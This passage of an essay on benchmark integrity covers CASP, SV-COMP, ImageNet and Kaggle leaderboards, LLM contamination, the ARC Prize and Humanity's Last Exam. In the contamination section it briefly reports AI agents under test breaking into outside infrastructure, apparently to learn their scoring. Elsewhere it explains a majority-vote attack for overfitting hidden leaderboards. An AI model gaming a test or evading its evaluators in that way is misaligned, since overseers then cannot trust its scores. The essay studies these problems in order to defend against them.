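CASP gets its targets at little cost, but someone has to pay the people who collect and process everything. For years the money came mainly from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), through a grant to the University of California, Davis. The grant record, NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for the 2023 fiscal year and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025.

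*CASP17?* (boboviz, 2025), a post on a protein-research forum, reproduces part of a July 2025 Science article about CASP's funding crisis. The organisers had applied in 2024 to renew what Science called an $800,000 grant, and NIH had given them no assurance about the future. Emergency money from the university would run out on 8 August, and the university had told the two researchers who run the programme that their jobs would end within weeks.

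By the end of July, Moult had told the health news site STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift, according to a later post in the same thread. DeepMind didn't disclose the amount, but the gift was meant to support CASP for about twelve months. That would have covered the 2026 prediction season but probably not the assessment and the conference. It is unclear who has funded CASP since then. Its website still lists the NIH institute behind the old grant as its sponsor, which could reflect new funding or an outdated line.

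The gift created a conflict of interest. DeepMind had won the contest, and most methods in CASP16 used some version of AlphaFold. John Jumper, who led the development of AlphaFold2, is on CASP's scientific advisory board. David Baker of the University of Washington, whose laboratory develops competing methods, is also on the board. His membership gives the board some balance, but it also means that competitors advise the contest.

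It would still be hard for a funder to change the scores. The ground truth comes from many laboratories, and the assessors are independent researchers who can't compete in what they judge. CASP also publishes the models and numerical results, so a rival can check the scoring wherever the experimental structure is public. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, raises a harder question about who holds the answers, because they exist before the test.

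Separating assessors from funders does less to protect decisions the organisers make before scoring begins, such as which categories to open and which targets to accept. A sponsor could influence these without speaking to an assessor. In 2026 the organisers openly looked for targets that DeepMind's program couldn't handle, which is fairly good evidence that the gift hadn't made them protective of the program. It isn't conclusive, because a developer also benefits from learning where its program fails.

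DeepMind may now have less at stake in the ranking. Scientific American (2026) reported in August that the company had broken up its AlphaFold team. Moult doubts that this will slow the field, because other groups now develop the methods themselves. But a company that has moved on to other work has less reason to pay for the next round.

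## SV-COMP: a public test set that its participants write and correct

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), held every year since 2012, publishes its test items and answers before the contest, whereas CASP depends on keeping its answers secret until participants have submitted their predictions. SV-COMP compares verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that another program can never go wrong in a particular way, or to find a case where it does. Ordinary testing tries some inputs, but a proof has to cover them all, which for a program that reads just two 32-bit numbers means about 18 billion billion.

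Each test item, called a verification task, consists of a program, a property and an expected verdict. The property might be that the program always terminates, or that it never uses memory it has already released. The verdict is "true" if every possible run has the property and "false" if at least one run violates it. Many SV-COMP tasks come from real software, such as Linux device drivers, and a contributor can easily get their verdicts wrong. In some hacking contests, by contrast, the organisers know that the verdict is "false" because they planted the flaw themselves.

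The organisers publish the tasks because the definition of the C language leaves the meaning of some programs open. According to SV-COMP's rules page, *Call for Participation — Procedure*, everyone has to agree on what a task means before a verifier can fairly lose points on it.

### One item from proposal to contest

In an invented example, a contributor submits a short C program that reads two whole numbers between 0 and 1.5 billion and finds their midpoint by adding them and halving the sum. The property is that no calculation overflows, meaning here that no result exceeds 2,147,483,647. The contributor enters "true", reasoning that the midpoint can't exceed 1.5 billion. The correct answer is "false", because the sum can reach 3 billion before the program halves it.

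Anyone can propose a task for the public repository. The program must contain all the code a verifier needs, and its licence must let others change and redistribute it. Organisers and participants then tidy up the new tasks. According to SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks*, they have removed programs with no stated property and fixed others that produced compiler warnings. The midpoint program would pass these checks because nothing is wrong with its form.

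The automated check that could catch the mistake comes in the training phase. Teams submit successive versions of their verifiers, and the organisers run each version on the relevant tasks and show everyone the results. Suppose five verifiers answer "false" on the midpoint program and two answer "true". A participant who lost points for "false" objects and shows that their verifier found an overflow with the inputs 1.2 billion and 1.3 billion. Anyone can run the program on those numbers to confirm the overflow. The contributor then corrects the verdict, and the two teams whose verifiers answered "true" learn that they have a bug to fix.

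About two weeks before training ends, the organisers freeze the tasks. Participants can still challenge a task after the final run, but any task that changes after the freeze is void for everyone that year. The county archive in the first section, by contrast, corrected its answers and rescored everyone. Voiding a task wastes an item, but it stops teams from gaining points by arguing for a different verdict. A team can still escape a penalty by getting a task voided.

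### Witnesses and the programs that check them

SV-COMP also asks verifiers for a witness, which is evidence that another program can check. A violation witness describes a run that breaks the property, and a correctness witness gives hints for a proof, such as the fact that a counter never exceeds 10 at a certain line. SV-COMP asks for witnesses because a vote among verifiers would be a poor way to correct the answers, since many of them use the same components and may make the same mistakes.

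Programs called validators check the witnesses. Where the rules require a witness, a verifier earns points for a correct verdict only if at least one validator confirms it. A validator gets 90 seconds for a violation witness and five minutes for a correctness witness, while the verifier gets 15 minutes. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, explain that the organisers cut the time for correctness witnesses from 15 minutes to encourage proofs that are much easier to check than to find. In the reachability category, which asks whether a program can ever call a given error function, the verifier ESBMC-kind came second with 7,273 solved tasks. It gave the right verdict on another 2,456 but earned no points for them because no validator confirmed its witnesses.

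An expected verdict that is wrongly "true" is much easier to correct than one that is wrongly "false", because a single bad run disproves "true", while disproving "false" requires showing that no bad run exists. For many tasks, including all those on memory safety, the contest supports no format for correctness witnesses. A verifier that answers "true" on these tasks needs only to match the expected verdict, and someone who doubts a "false" may have to study the program by hand.

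Some errors probably survive because no participant loses points from them. The best verifier for reachability in 2026 solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks. If no verifier can decide a task, its expected verdict can be wrong for years without anyone having a reason to object. The repository records every change, but the 2026 report doesn't give the total number of corrected verdicts, so the error rate is hard to compare with that of expert exams.

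Validators make mistakes too, and SV-COMP ranks them in a separate track. In 2026 they checked 229,118 witnesses produced by verifiers and 135 written by hand. If it isn't known whether a witness is correct, the organisers go by the validators' votes, provided at least two reach a decision and 75% of those agree. CPAchecker, which won one reachability ranking for validators, rejected 131 witnesses that the organisers counted as correct. Beyer and Strejček admit that such counts aren't completely objective, because many of the answers used to judge the validators come from the validators themselves.

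### The price of a wrong verdict

The current rules give these points for each task:

| Verifier's answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "True": the program has the property | +2 | −32 |
| "False": the program violates the property | +1 | −16 |
| "Unknown", a crash or a timeout | 0 | 0 |

A correct "true" earns more points because the organisers expect proving a program correct to be harder than finding a bug. They also want a verifier that guesses at random to score below zero. On a set with equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, a verifier that picked "true" or "false" with equal probability would lose an average of 11.25 points per task.

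In a set of 100 programs, 60 might have the property and 40 might violate it. A cautious verifier proves 35 of the first group, finds bugs in 25 of the second, and answers "unknown" on the rest. It scores 35 × 2 + 25 = 95. A bold verifier never answers "unknown" and is right on 57 of the 60 and 38 of the 40. It earns 57 × 2 + 38 = 152 points, then loses 3 × 16 for false alarms and 2 × 32 for missed bugs, which leaves 40. The cautious verifier scores more than twice as high, even though it is right on only 60% of the tasks and the bold one is right on 95%.

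In the 2026 category for concurrent programs, which do several things at once, the newcomer iekke solved 2,473 tasks and Dartagnan solved 2,052. But iekke gave 66 wrong verdicts to Dartagnan's four, and finished behind it with 3,428 points to 3,516.

The rule also determines how sure a verifier should be before it answers. If the probability that a program has the property is q, answering "true" gains 2q − 32(1 − q) points on average, assuming a validator accepts any witness required. This is positive only if q is above 32/34, or about 94%. The threshold for answering "false" is the same, a probability of 16/17 that the program lacks the property. Calling a program safe is therefore no riskier than raising an alarm, because both the penalty for being wrong and the reward for being right are twice as large. If a missed danger matters much more than a false alarm, as it usually does in a safety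 test, the organiser should raise only the penalty for a wrong "true". Raising it to 198 points, with the reward still at 2, would raise the threshold for "true" to 99%.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with C programs | 33,353 | 36,402 |
| Tasks with Java programs | 1,345 | 1,731 |
| Verifiers | 62 | 74 |
| Validators | 18 | 20 |

The 2026 contest also had 254 trial tasks in SV-LIB, a new format whose meaning is defined more precisely than C's. The contest's 74 verifiers included 29 from earlier years whose teams hadn't entered them again. The organisers ran these for comparison but left them out of the rankings.

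SV-COMP renews its test set mainly by adding to it. The second contest, in 2013, had 2,315 programs, according to SoSy-Lab's *Publications about Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP Report)*. In 2026, one category based on an Intel security module grew from 146 to 836 tasks, which accounts for more than a fifth of that year's increase in C tasks. Some items overlap, as in CASP; for example, the same collection of array programs supplies tasks for four properties.

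SV-COMP pays nothing for expert answers, but it depends heavily on a computing cluster at LMU Munich, where the contest's founder, Dirk Beyer, works. In 2026 the training runs took 71 years of processor time and the final runs took 17, all on that cluster. About a third of the cluster was unavailable during the final phase because a network switch had failed.

### A jury of competitors

Disputes go to a jury of the two chairs and a representative of each registered verifier and validator, so competitors help settle them. Each member with an entry also reviews three or four of the submitted papers and systems, according to SV-COMP's *Program Committee / Competition Jury*. The jury can decide which tasks count. In 2024 it disqualified Deagle, a verifier that won the concurrency category two years later. Until 2025 the jury also checked whether each entry met the conditions for taking part,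 but an organising committee now does this.

Participants can propose changes to SV-COMP's rules. Levente Bajczi, who represents two verifiers and sits on the organising committee, edited a public proposal for the 2026 contest, *Update rules.php to specify what verdict formats are accepted*.

The jury has a conflict of interest, and its votes aren't evenly spread across institutions. Jury members from LMU Munich represent seven of the 45 verifiers whose teams actively took part. Verifiers from the universities of the two chairs, Beyer and Jan Strejček, came second and third overall in 2026.

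Still, the arrangement is easier to defend here than it would be in most contests. The jurors are rivals, so a decision that unfairly helps one team will usually hurt several others. They are also the people most likely to understand the programs. Most importantly, many disputes depend on evidence that anyone can check. The organisers publish the tasks, the results and the scoring software, and every verifier must be available for download, so an outsider can repeat the contest. Other researchers have reproduced the main results of the 2023 edition. A jury of AI developers deciding whether a chatbot's answer was harmful would have the same conflict of interest, but much less evidence that anyone can check to limit the effects of that conflict.

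### Tuning to a public set

Since the expected verdicts are public, a dishonest team could build a verifier that recognises each task and looks up the answer. The rules forbid verifiers from using a program's name or category to choose their settings, and from recognising tasks by their comments and variable names. The organisers may change these details to defeat such tricks. A copied verdict also isn't enough where the rules require a witness.

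Honest tuning is harder to prevent. A team may spend a year on the kinds of loops that appear in the repository and neglect others that are more common in real software. In *Demonstrating ARG-V's Generation of Realistic Java Benchmarks for SV-COMP*, Moloney, Dyer and Sherman (2026) point out that the choice of programs influences how developers build their verifiers. They argue that new programs should be checked to see whether verifiers behave differently on them than on the old ones. Their tool, ARG-V, turns Java projects from GitHub into tasks, and it supplied some of the new Java tasks in 2026.

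The set is still hard despite tuning. The overall winner in 2026 scored 31,472 out of a possible 60,609, after fifteen contests with public answers. But without a held-out set, nobody can tell from the scores how much worse the verifiers would do on unfamiliar programs.

Language models would need stricter protection against contamination. The organisers also publish the witnesses in *Verification Witnesses from Verification Tools (SV-COMP 2026)*, so a model trained on them could reproduce both a verdict and its evidence from memory.

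### Items that suit their authors

Participants know which programs their own verifiers handle well and can contribute more programs like those. The concurrency set has folders named after the verifiers Deagle, Goblint and Theta, which suggests that their teams supplied the tasks. Two rules limit this advantage. A new category needs at least three teams or tools, and a team that enters a category must run its verifier on every task in it. Rivals also see the tasks during training and can contribute their own, but this helps a small team less if it has no time to write tasks.

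In 2026 Huawei sponsored a trial category of 66 tasks from the concurrency set. Dartagnan, whose jury representative works for Huawei, came first with 71 points out of 123. Deagle, the winner on the full concurrency set, scored −11. The result needn't mean that anyone chose the tasks unfairly, because a company that sponsors prizes for one kind of program is likely to have developed a tool for it too. The organisers had excluded teams with Huawei employees from the prizes, and the €3,000 first prize went to Goblint.

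### How category weights decided the 2026 winner

SV-COMP combines scores so that every category counts equally, whatever its size. If a verifier scores sᵢ in category i, which has nᵢ tasks, and there are k categories, its total is

(s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ + … + sₖ/nₖ) × (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / k.

The first factor is the sum of each category's average points per task. The second is the average number of tasks per category, which was 6,067 in 2026.

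UAutomizer, from the University of Freiburg, won with 31,472 points, and CPAchecker, from LMU Munich, came second with 27,979. But CPAchecker solved more tasks, 21,632 to UAutomizer's 16,550, and made fewer mistakes. Adding up the six main category scores without weights would have put CPAchecker first, with 30,780 points to UAutomizer's 29,363.

Most of the reversal came from two categories. UAutomizer led by 1,464 points on termination, which is whether a program always stops. That category has only 2,146 tasks, so the lead became about 4,140 points in the total. CPAchecker's lead of 4,623 points on reachability shrank to about 1,950 because that category has 14,375 tasks.

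The organisers use weights because otherwise anyone who contributed a huge batch of similar programs could decide the contest. That is a good reason to limit the influence of large categories, but it doesn't show that termination matters as much as reachability, and no formula can settle that for every user. For somebody choosing a verifier, the results in the category closest to their own software are a much more useful guide than the overall winner. The weights show little sign of favouritism, since the founder's own university would have come first without them.

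### When nobody knows the verdict

In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), even the person who contributed an item may not know its true verdict. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon. An item might ask whether any tiny change to a photograph can make a network give it a different label. If a verifier finds such a change, the organisers can confirm it by running the network on the altered photograph. If one verifier reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, the property probably holds, but the proof may contain an error, and several verifiers may share that error. When verifiers disagree, a valid counterexample shows which of them is wrong. If no verifier reaches a decision, the item has no usable verdict. A false proof may therefore go unpenalised unless another verifier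 finds a counterexample, so a verifier's score depends partly on the strength of the other entries.

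## ImageNet, Kaggle and the ARC Prize: hidden test sets and how they wear out

The best-known contest in image recognition kept its test answers hidden, whereas SV-COMP publishes them. ImageNet is a collection of photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, sorted by what they show. Its creators paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that matched each label. From 2010 to 2017, the creators ran a yearly contest called the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). Teams received labelled photographs for training and 100,000 test photographs without labels. To get a score, a team uploaded its program's guesses to a server, which compared them with the hidden labels and returned only the error rate.

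An evaluation server lets researchers test their systems all year without the organisers having to run anyone's software. But each score reveals a little about the hidden labels, so a held-out set becomes less reliable with use, even if nobody sees the answers. ImageNet limited each team to two submissions a week.

Kaggle, a platform that has hosted machine-learning contests since 2010, adds a second safeguard. It usually shuffles the test items and divides them into two parts. Participants submit answers to all the items without knowing which part each belongs to. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows their scores on one part. When the contest closes, Kaggle reveals their scores on the other part, and this private leaderboard decides who wins. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) likewise recommends that any contest judge participants only on items for which the server has never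 reported a score.

### Baidu's thirty accounts

In 2015, the ImageNet organisers caught a team from the Chinese company Baidu evading the weekly limit on submissions. According to the organisers' announcement, ImageNet (2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March.

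The organisers described two advantages this could give a team. The team could submit many slightly different versions of a program and report the one that happened to score best. It could also use the scores to decide which methods to develop further, a choice the test data should never influence.

The leading companies' error rates were very close at the time. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu claimed 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. On 100,000 photographs, an error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 versions were equally good and made unrelated errors, the best would beat the average by about 2.7 standard errors, or 0.18 points, which is most of Baidu's lead over Google. Luck alone probably contributed less, because versions of one program fail on many of the same pictures. But this estimate leaves out the second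 advantage, which is much harder to calculate.

The organisers told Baidu that its results weren't directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months. The ban covered all the ILSVRC tasks because they shared parts of their data. Ren Wu, who signed the team's message to the community, apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu then held an inquiry and dismissed him. He told AIwire (2015) that the team hadn't broken any rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

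### How much a thousand submissions reveal

Submitting many times does surprisingly little harm if a team chooses all its submissions before seeing any scores. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, says that the score of one submission on n independent items differs from its true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For k submissions, the probability that at least one score is that far out is at most k times as large. Setting 2k·e^(−2ε²n) equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives the largest error to expect. With probability at least 1 − d, all k scores are within

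√( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

of the true accuracies. For d = 0.05, the limits in percentage points are:

| Items | 1 submission | 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Going from one submission to a thousand less than doubles the possible error, because the number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm. Using a hundred times as many test items reduces the possible error to a tenth.

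The guarantee fails when a team uses earlier scores to choose its next submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack that doesn't require looking at the test items. On a test with yes-or-no answers, the attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that scored above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each of these sets matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

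Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 4,000 items on the public leaderboard and 8,000 on the private one. With 700 random submissions, about 350 score above 50%, and each of these is right on about 50.6% of the public items. A majority vote of these 350 submissions should be right on about 59% of the public items. It is right on half of the private items, because the public scores contain no information about the private labels. The public score is therefore about 9 points too high, while the formula for fixed submissions allows an error of only 3.6 points.

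The error from this attack grows with √(k/n), so four times as many submissions roughly double it. The attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items, so rounding has to be coarse to stop it. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a rule called the Ladder, under which the server reports a submission's score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise the server repeats the old best score, so the team can't tell whether the new submission was slightly better or much worse.

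In one version, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Suppose a team's best submission is right on 70.0% of 4,000 items. A new one corrects 106 of its errors but gets 94 other items newly wrong, for a score of 70.3%. The two submissions differ on 200 items, so the standard error of the difference is √200 / 4,000, or about 0.35 points. The gain of 0.3 points is smaller than this, so the server reports 70.0% again. If the new submission had gained 110 items and lost 90, the server would have reported its score of 70.5%.

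The Ladder works because a team can pass the margin only a limited number of times and learns very little from the submissions in between. Its worst-case error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Ignoring logarithms, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, so halving it takes eight times as many items, compared with four times for a simple test. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the guarantee by adding randomness, which lowers the factor from eight to about 5.7.

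Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Its rankings were very close to Kaggle's, with only a few swaps in the top ten. That suggests the Ladder does little harm to honest participants, but the contest had shown little overfitting, so there was little for it to prevent.

The Ladder is also vulnerable to Baidu's method. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Against a team with 30 accounts, the organisers would need about 30 times as many items, which is much more work than checking who is behind each account.

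### Little overfitting in practice

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined whether years of heavy use had worn out the ImageNet test set. The researchers built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, closely following the original procedure. They took Flickr pictures uploaded in about the same years and had Mechanical Turk workers check them. Then they ran dozens of existing models on the new set.

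Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. There were three possible explanations:

- chance in the choice of new photographs
- overfitting to the old test set
- a systematic difference between the old and new photographs

Chance could account for only about 1 point of the drop. AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, fell by 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The leading model from 2018 fell by less, 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%, even though overfitting should have hurt the later models most, because researchers had tuned them on the old set for longer. A model's new accuracy was generally close to 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points. A 10-point gain on the old test was therefore worth about 11 on the new one, and the models stayed in nearly the same order.

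The new photographs were probably harder. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest pictures they had collected, the models were almost exactly as accurate as they had been originally. A small difference in how people select photographs can therefore change a score as much as five years of research did. As with TREC's assessors, the ranking stayed the same even though the scores changed.

Kaggle's split allows a cleaner comparison because the public and private items are usually divided at random. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no overfitting in most of them. Even among the top submissions, the effect on accuracy was typically below 1 percentage point. The exceptions usually had very small test sets or non-random splits. In a contest on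 brain recordings, for example, the organisers divided the data by person, so the public and private items came from different people.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the results are good because researchers may be following the Ladder's rule without knowing it, if they use the score only to check whether a new version is well above the last one.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on submissions improve reliability. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle had such limits. Its participants also had little to gain from overfitting, since the private leaderboard decided who won. The evidence shows that ordinary research did little damage to hidden test sets, but not what happens when a company can advertise the public score.

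### When the participant has read the web

The image classifiers in these studies learned mostly from a fixed collection of training photographs. Developers train language models on much of the text on the web, which often includes test sets, discussions of them and the documents behind the questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that up to 45% of some common test sets had leaked into training data. These estimates measure overlap and don't show how much scores rose as a result.

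A more direct test is to write new questions like the old ones. Researchers did this with GSM1k, which is modelled on a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Cruz and Aji (2026) report in *LLM Olympiad* that accuracy fell by up to 13% for models in the Phi and Mistral families. On ImageNet, every model lost a similar amount, which suggested that the new items were harder. A drop concentrated in certain families is better evidence that those models had seen the old problems or something very similar.

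Keeping the items off the web doesn't fully prevent contamination. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally sends the questions to the developer's servers, and the developer could keep them and train the next model on them. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) lists this route alongside web crawling and notes that developers often train smaller models on text written by larger ones. A leaked item can therefore reach a model whose developer never collected it.

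*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by which remedy works. It defines contamination broadly enough to include background information that gives away an answer.

| Type | What reaches the system | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, even if someone has reworded or translated it | Keep the items secret |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Track sources, or require facts from several |
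| Temporal | The outcome of an event the system should predict | Ask about events still undecided when training ended |
| Distributional | Many similar items | Change the names and numbers and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Isolate the test and review what the system did |

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. If the questions come from published medical case reports, for example, a model trained on those reports can recall the diagnosis without having seen the question. CASP has a similar problem because a secret target may closely resemble a structure in the public archive.

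The distributional type is harder to define, because learning from similar problems is also how people become good at mathematics. Angulo and colleagues suggest that evaluators decide in advance which changes to a problem shouldn't matter, such as using different names, and report scores with and without those changes. A drop larger than chance would explain would be evidence that the model relied on a familiar pattern.

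Acquired contamination depends on the individual test run, so the people who wrote the items can't rule it out in advance. A model can find answers by searching the web, and in some programming tests the project's version history already contained the fix. Telling a model not to look for answers isn't enough, because the evaluator would then be relying on the system under test to obey. In July 2026, agents under test broke into outside infrastructure, apparently to learn how they were scored.

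Angulo and colleagues also had two outside coders examine how developers, testers and benchmark authors report their results. None of the 38 documents in the final sample addressed all five types of contamination, and only 13% fully reported how much computing effort and how many attempts the system had. The coders often disagreed about whether a category applied, especially for acquired contamination, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall finding that most reports omit this information.

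### Repairing a contaminated score

If leaks can't be avoided, it may be possible to estimate what a model would have scored without them. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers put some test items into the training data and leave others out. Because the developers know which items the model has seen, they can measure how its responses to the two groups differ, and use that difference to estimate the probability that it has memorised any other item.

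A second estimate, from another language model, gives the probability that the model would have answered the item correctly without having seen it. If m is the probability of memorisation, c is the probability of a correct answer without it, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the item counts as

m × c + (1 − m) × y.

A correct answer that has an 80% chance of having been memorised, and a 40% chance of being right without memorisation, would therefore count as 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 instead of 1.

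Wei and colleagues tested the method on two models trained almost identically, except that only one had seen the test items. The other model's score showed what the first should have scored without seeing them. They simulated tests of 500 questions from MMLU, a common set of exam questions, with 30% of the items contaminated. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Contamination | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
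|---|---|---|
| Light, random items | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Heavy, random items | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Heavy, easy items | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Heavy, hard items | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works very well when contamination is heavy and affects items at random. But it makes the score much less accurate when the leaked items are easy ones that the model would have answered correctly anyway, and evaluators usually won't know which case applies. The experiment also covered only exact copies. Because the method needs the developer's cooperation, it may be useful inside a company that wants accurate scores, but it gives an outside organiser little protection from a company that doesn't.

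Al-Lawati and colleagues propose instead to publish test questions in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. The organiser would run each question through a reference model and release the model's internal numbers without the text. Other developers would translate these numbers into a form their own models could use. The proposal works only if nobody can recover the text, which is hard to ensure because the numbers in a model's first layer depend on little more than each word and its position. Anyone with a copy of the reference model could try to find the words that produce them.

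They developed the idea because the usual remedies have drawbacks. Private test sets make it hard for outsiders to check the results, and constantly renewed ones, like TREC's topics, make it hard to compare scores over time.

For some uses, contamination doesn't matter. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot, which people will repeatedly ask how much a monthly pass costs. It makes no difference whether the chatbot memorised the answer. He proves that an evaluator who sees only a model's answers to possibly leaked items can't reliably estimate its accuracy unless a fairly small number of questions make up most of the real use. The result is little help to someone testing whether a model can solve new problems, such as finding an unknown flaw in a program.

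### Twenty-seven private variants

Even without leaked answers, a company can get a misleading score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Cruz and Aji cite a 2025 study that found providers tested up to 27 private variants there before making one public.

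If 27 variants are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest score will be, on average, about two standard errors above their true level. In practice some variants are better than others, and choosing the best is a sensible way to develop a product. But the winning score includes some luck, and readers can't correct for this if they don't know how many variants the company tried.

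The remedy is to use separate data for choosing a variant and for scoring it. A company can choose a variant with one set of votes and collect new votes for the published score. Kaggle's two leaderboards make the same separation, and CASP's limit on models and its first-choice rule serve the same purpose. Cruz and Aji go further and propose a sealed one-time exam, for which developers would have to commit to one version before the questions were released.

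### The ARC Prize's three levels of secrecy

The ARC Prize combines several of these protections. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of its puzzles in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation now maintains the puzzles and runs the contest on Kaggle. It keeps three sets of puzzles for evaluation:

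| Set | Who can see it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Practice |
| Semi-private | The foundation, and companies whose servers receive the puzzles during a test | Scoring commercial models |
| Private | The foundation, with the puzzles also stored on Kaggle | The prize contest, where programs run without internet access |

The semi-private set is a compromise. The foundation can't test a commercial model without sending it the puzzles, so it has to trust the company not to keep them. If a company did train on them, the private set would still be safe. But the foundation can't use the private set to test the company's model unless the company hands over the model or runs it in a secure enclave, hardware that would hide the puzzles from the company.

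The foundation also tests the puzzles on people. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues (2025) kept an evaluation puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, so a program's low score can't be blamed on unsolvable puzzles. The foundation also uses the human results to help make the three sets equally difficult. Otherwise, a program might score lower on the private set just because the puzzles there were harder, as happened with the new ImageNet photographs.

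In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The score takes into account how many moves a system needs compared with people. Human testers solved every game between them, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but individual testers may not have solved them all.

The best commercial model scored 0.5% on the semi-private set at release. The foundation reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by 24 July. On 3 September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. Astra scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information a model keeps available during a long session.

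Contamination can't easily explain the 37-point gap between the harnesses, because both tests used the same model and any leaked games should have helped it in both. But contamination could have raised both scores, and comparing them can't rule that out.

The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, because comparing 99.9% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% would credit Astra with improvements that came from the harness. The 99.9% score is more useful for judging what the system can do with its developer's tools. It is also usually the relevant score for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a person trying to cause harm would use the best tools available.

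Systems using OpenAI's harness saturated ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its release. The 2019 version lasted much longer, but Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on it by July 2026. Errors in the ground truth can also hide differences between systems. Cruz and Aji describe two language models that made the same number of errors on a set of school mathematics problems. After researchers removed the faulty problems, one model had eight times as many errors as the other.

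## Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath: paying experts for questions

Researchers could remove the faulty school mathematics problems because they could solve every problem themselves. Mistakes are much harder to find when only a few specialists can answer a question. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a public set of 2,500 such questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, released it in January 2025. Leading language models already scored above 90% on MMLU, so the organisers wanted a test that the models would fail. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of an inscription on a Roman tombstone.

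### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an open call for questions with $500,000 in prizes. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author, and nearly 1,000 people contributed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, Scale AI paid for the prizes, organisers from Scale AI and the Center judged the questions, and Scale AI's employees and the contest's organisers couldn't win.

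Contributors had to supply an answer and a written solution with each question. Before they could submit it, the website put the question to several models, including GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI. If the question required an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. On a multiple-choice question one model could be right, since it might have guessed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve the surviving questions, and the organisers and a smaller group of reviewers chose the final set. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give the number left at each stage:

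| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the website | more than 70,000 |
| Questions that the models failed | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review | about 6,000 |
| Public set | 2,500 |

The organisers also kept a private set of questions, and later collected a second private set from people who had missed the first call. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

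Reviewers didn't have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes, and few graduate-level questions can be checked that quickly. The accuracy of the answer key therefore depended mainly on the contributors, who stood to gain money or a publication if the models' answers differed from theirs.

### Why the filter collects wrong answers

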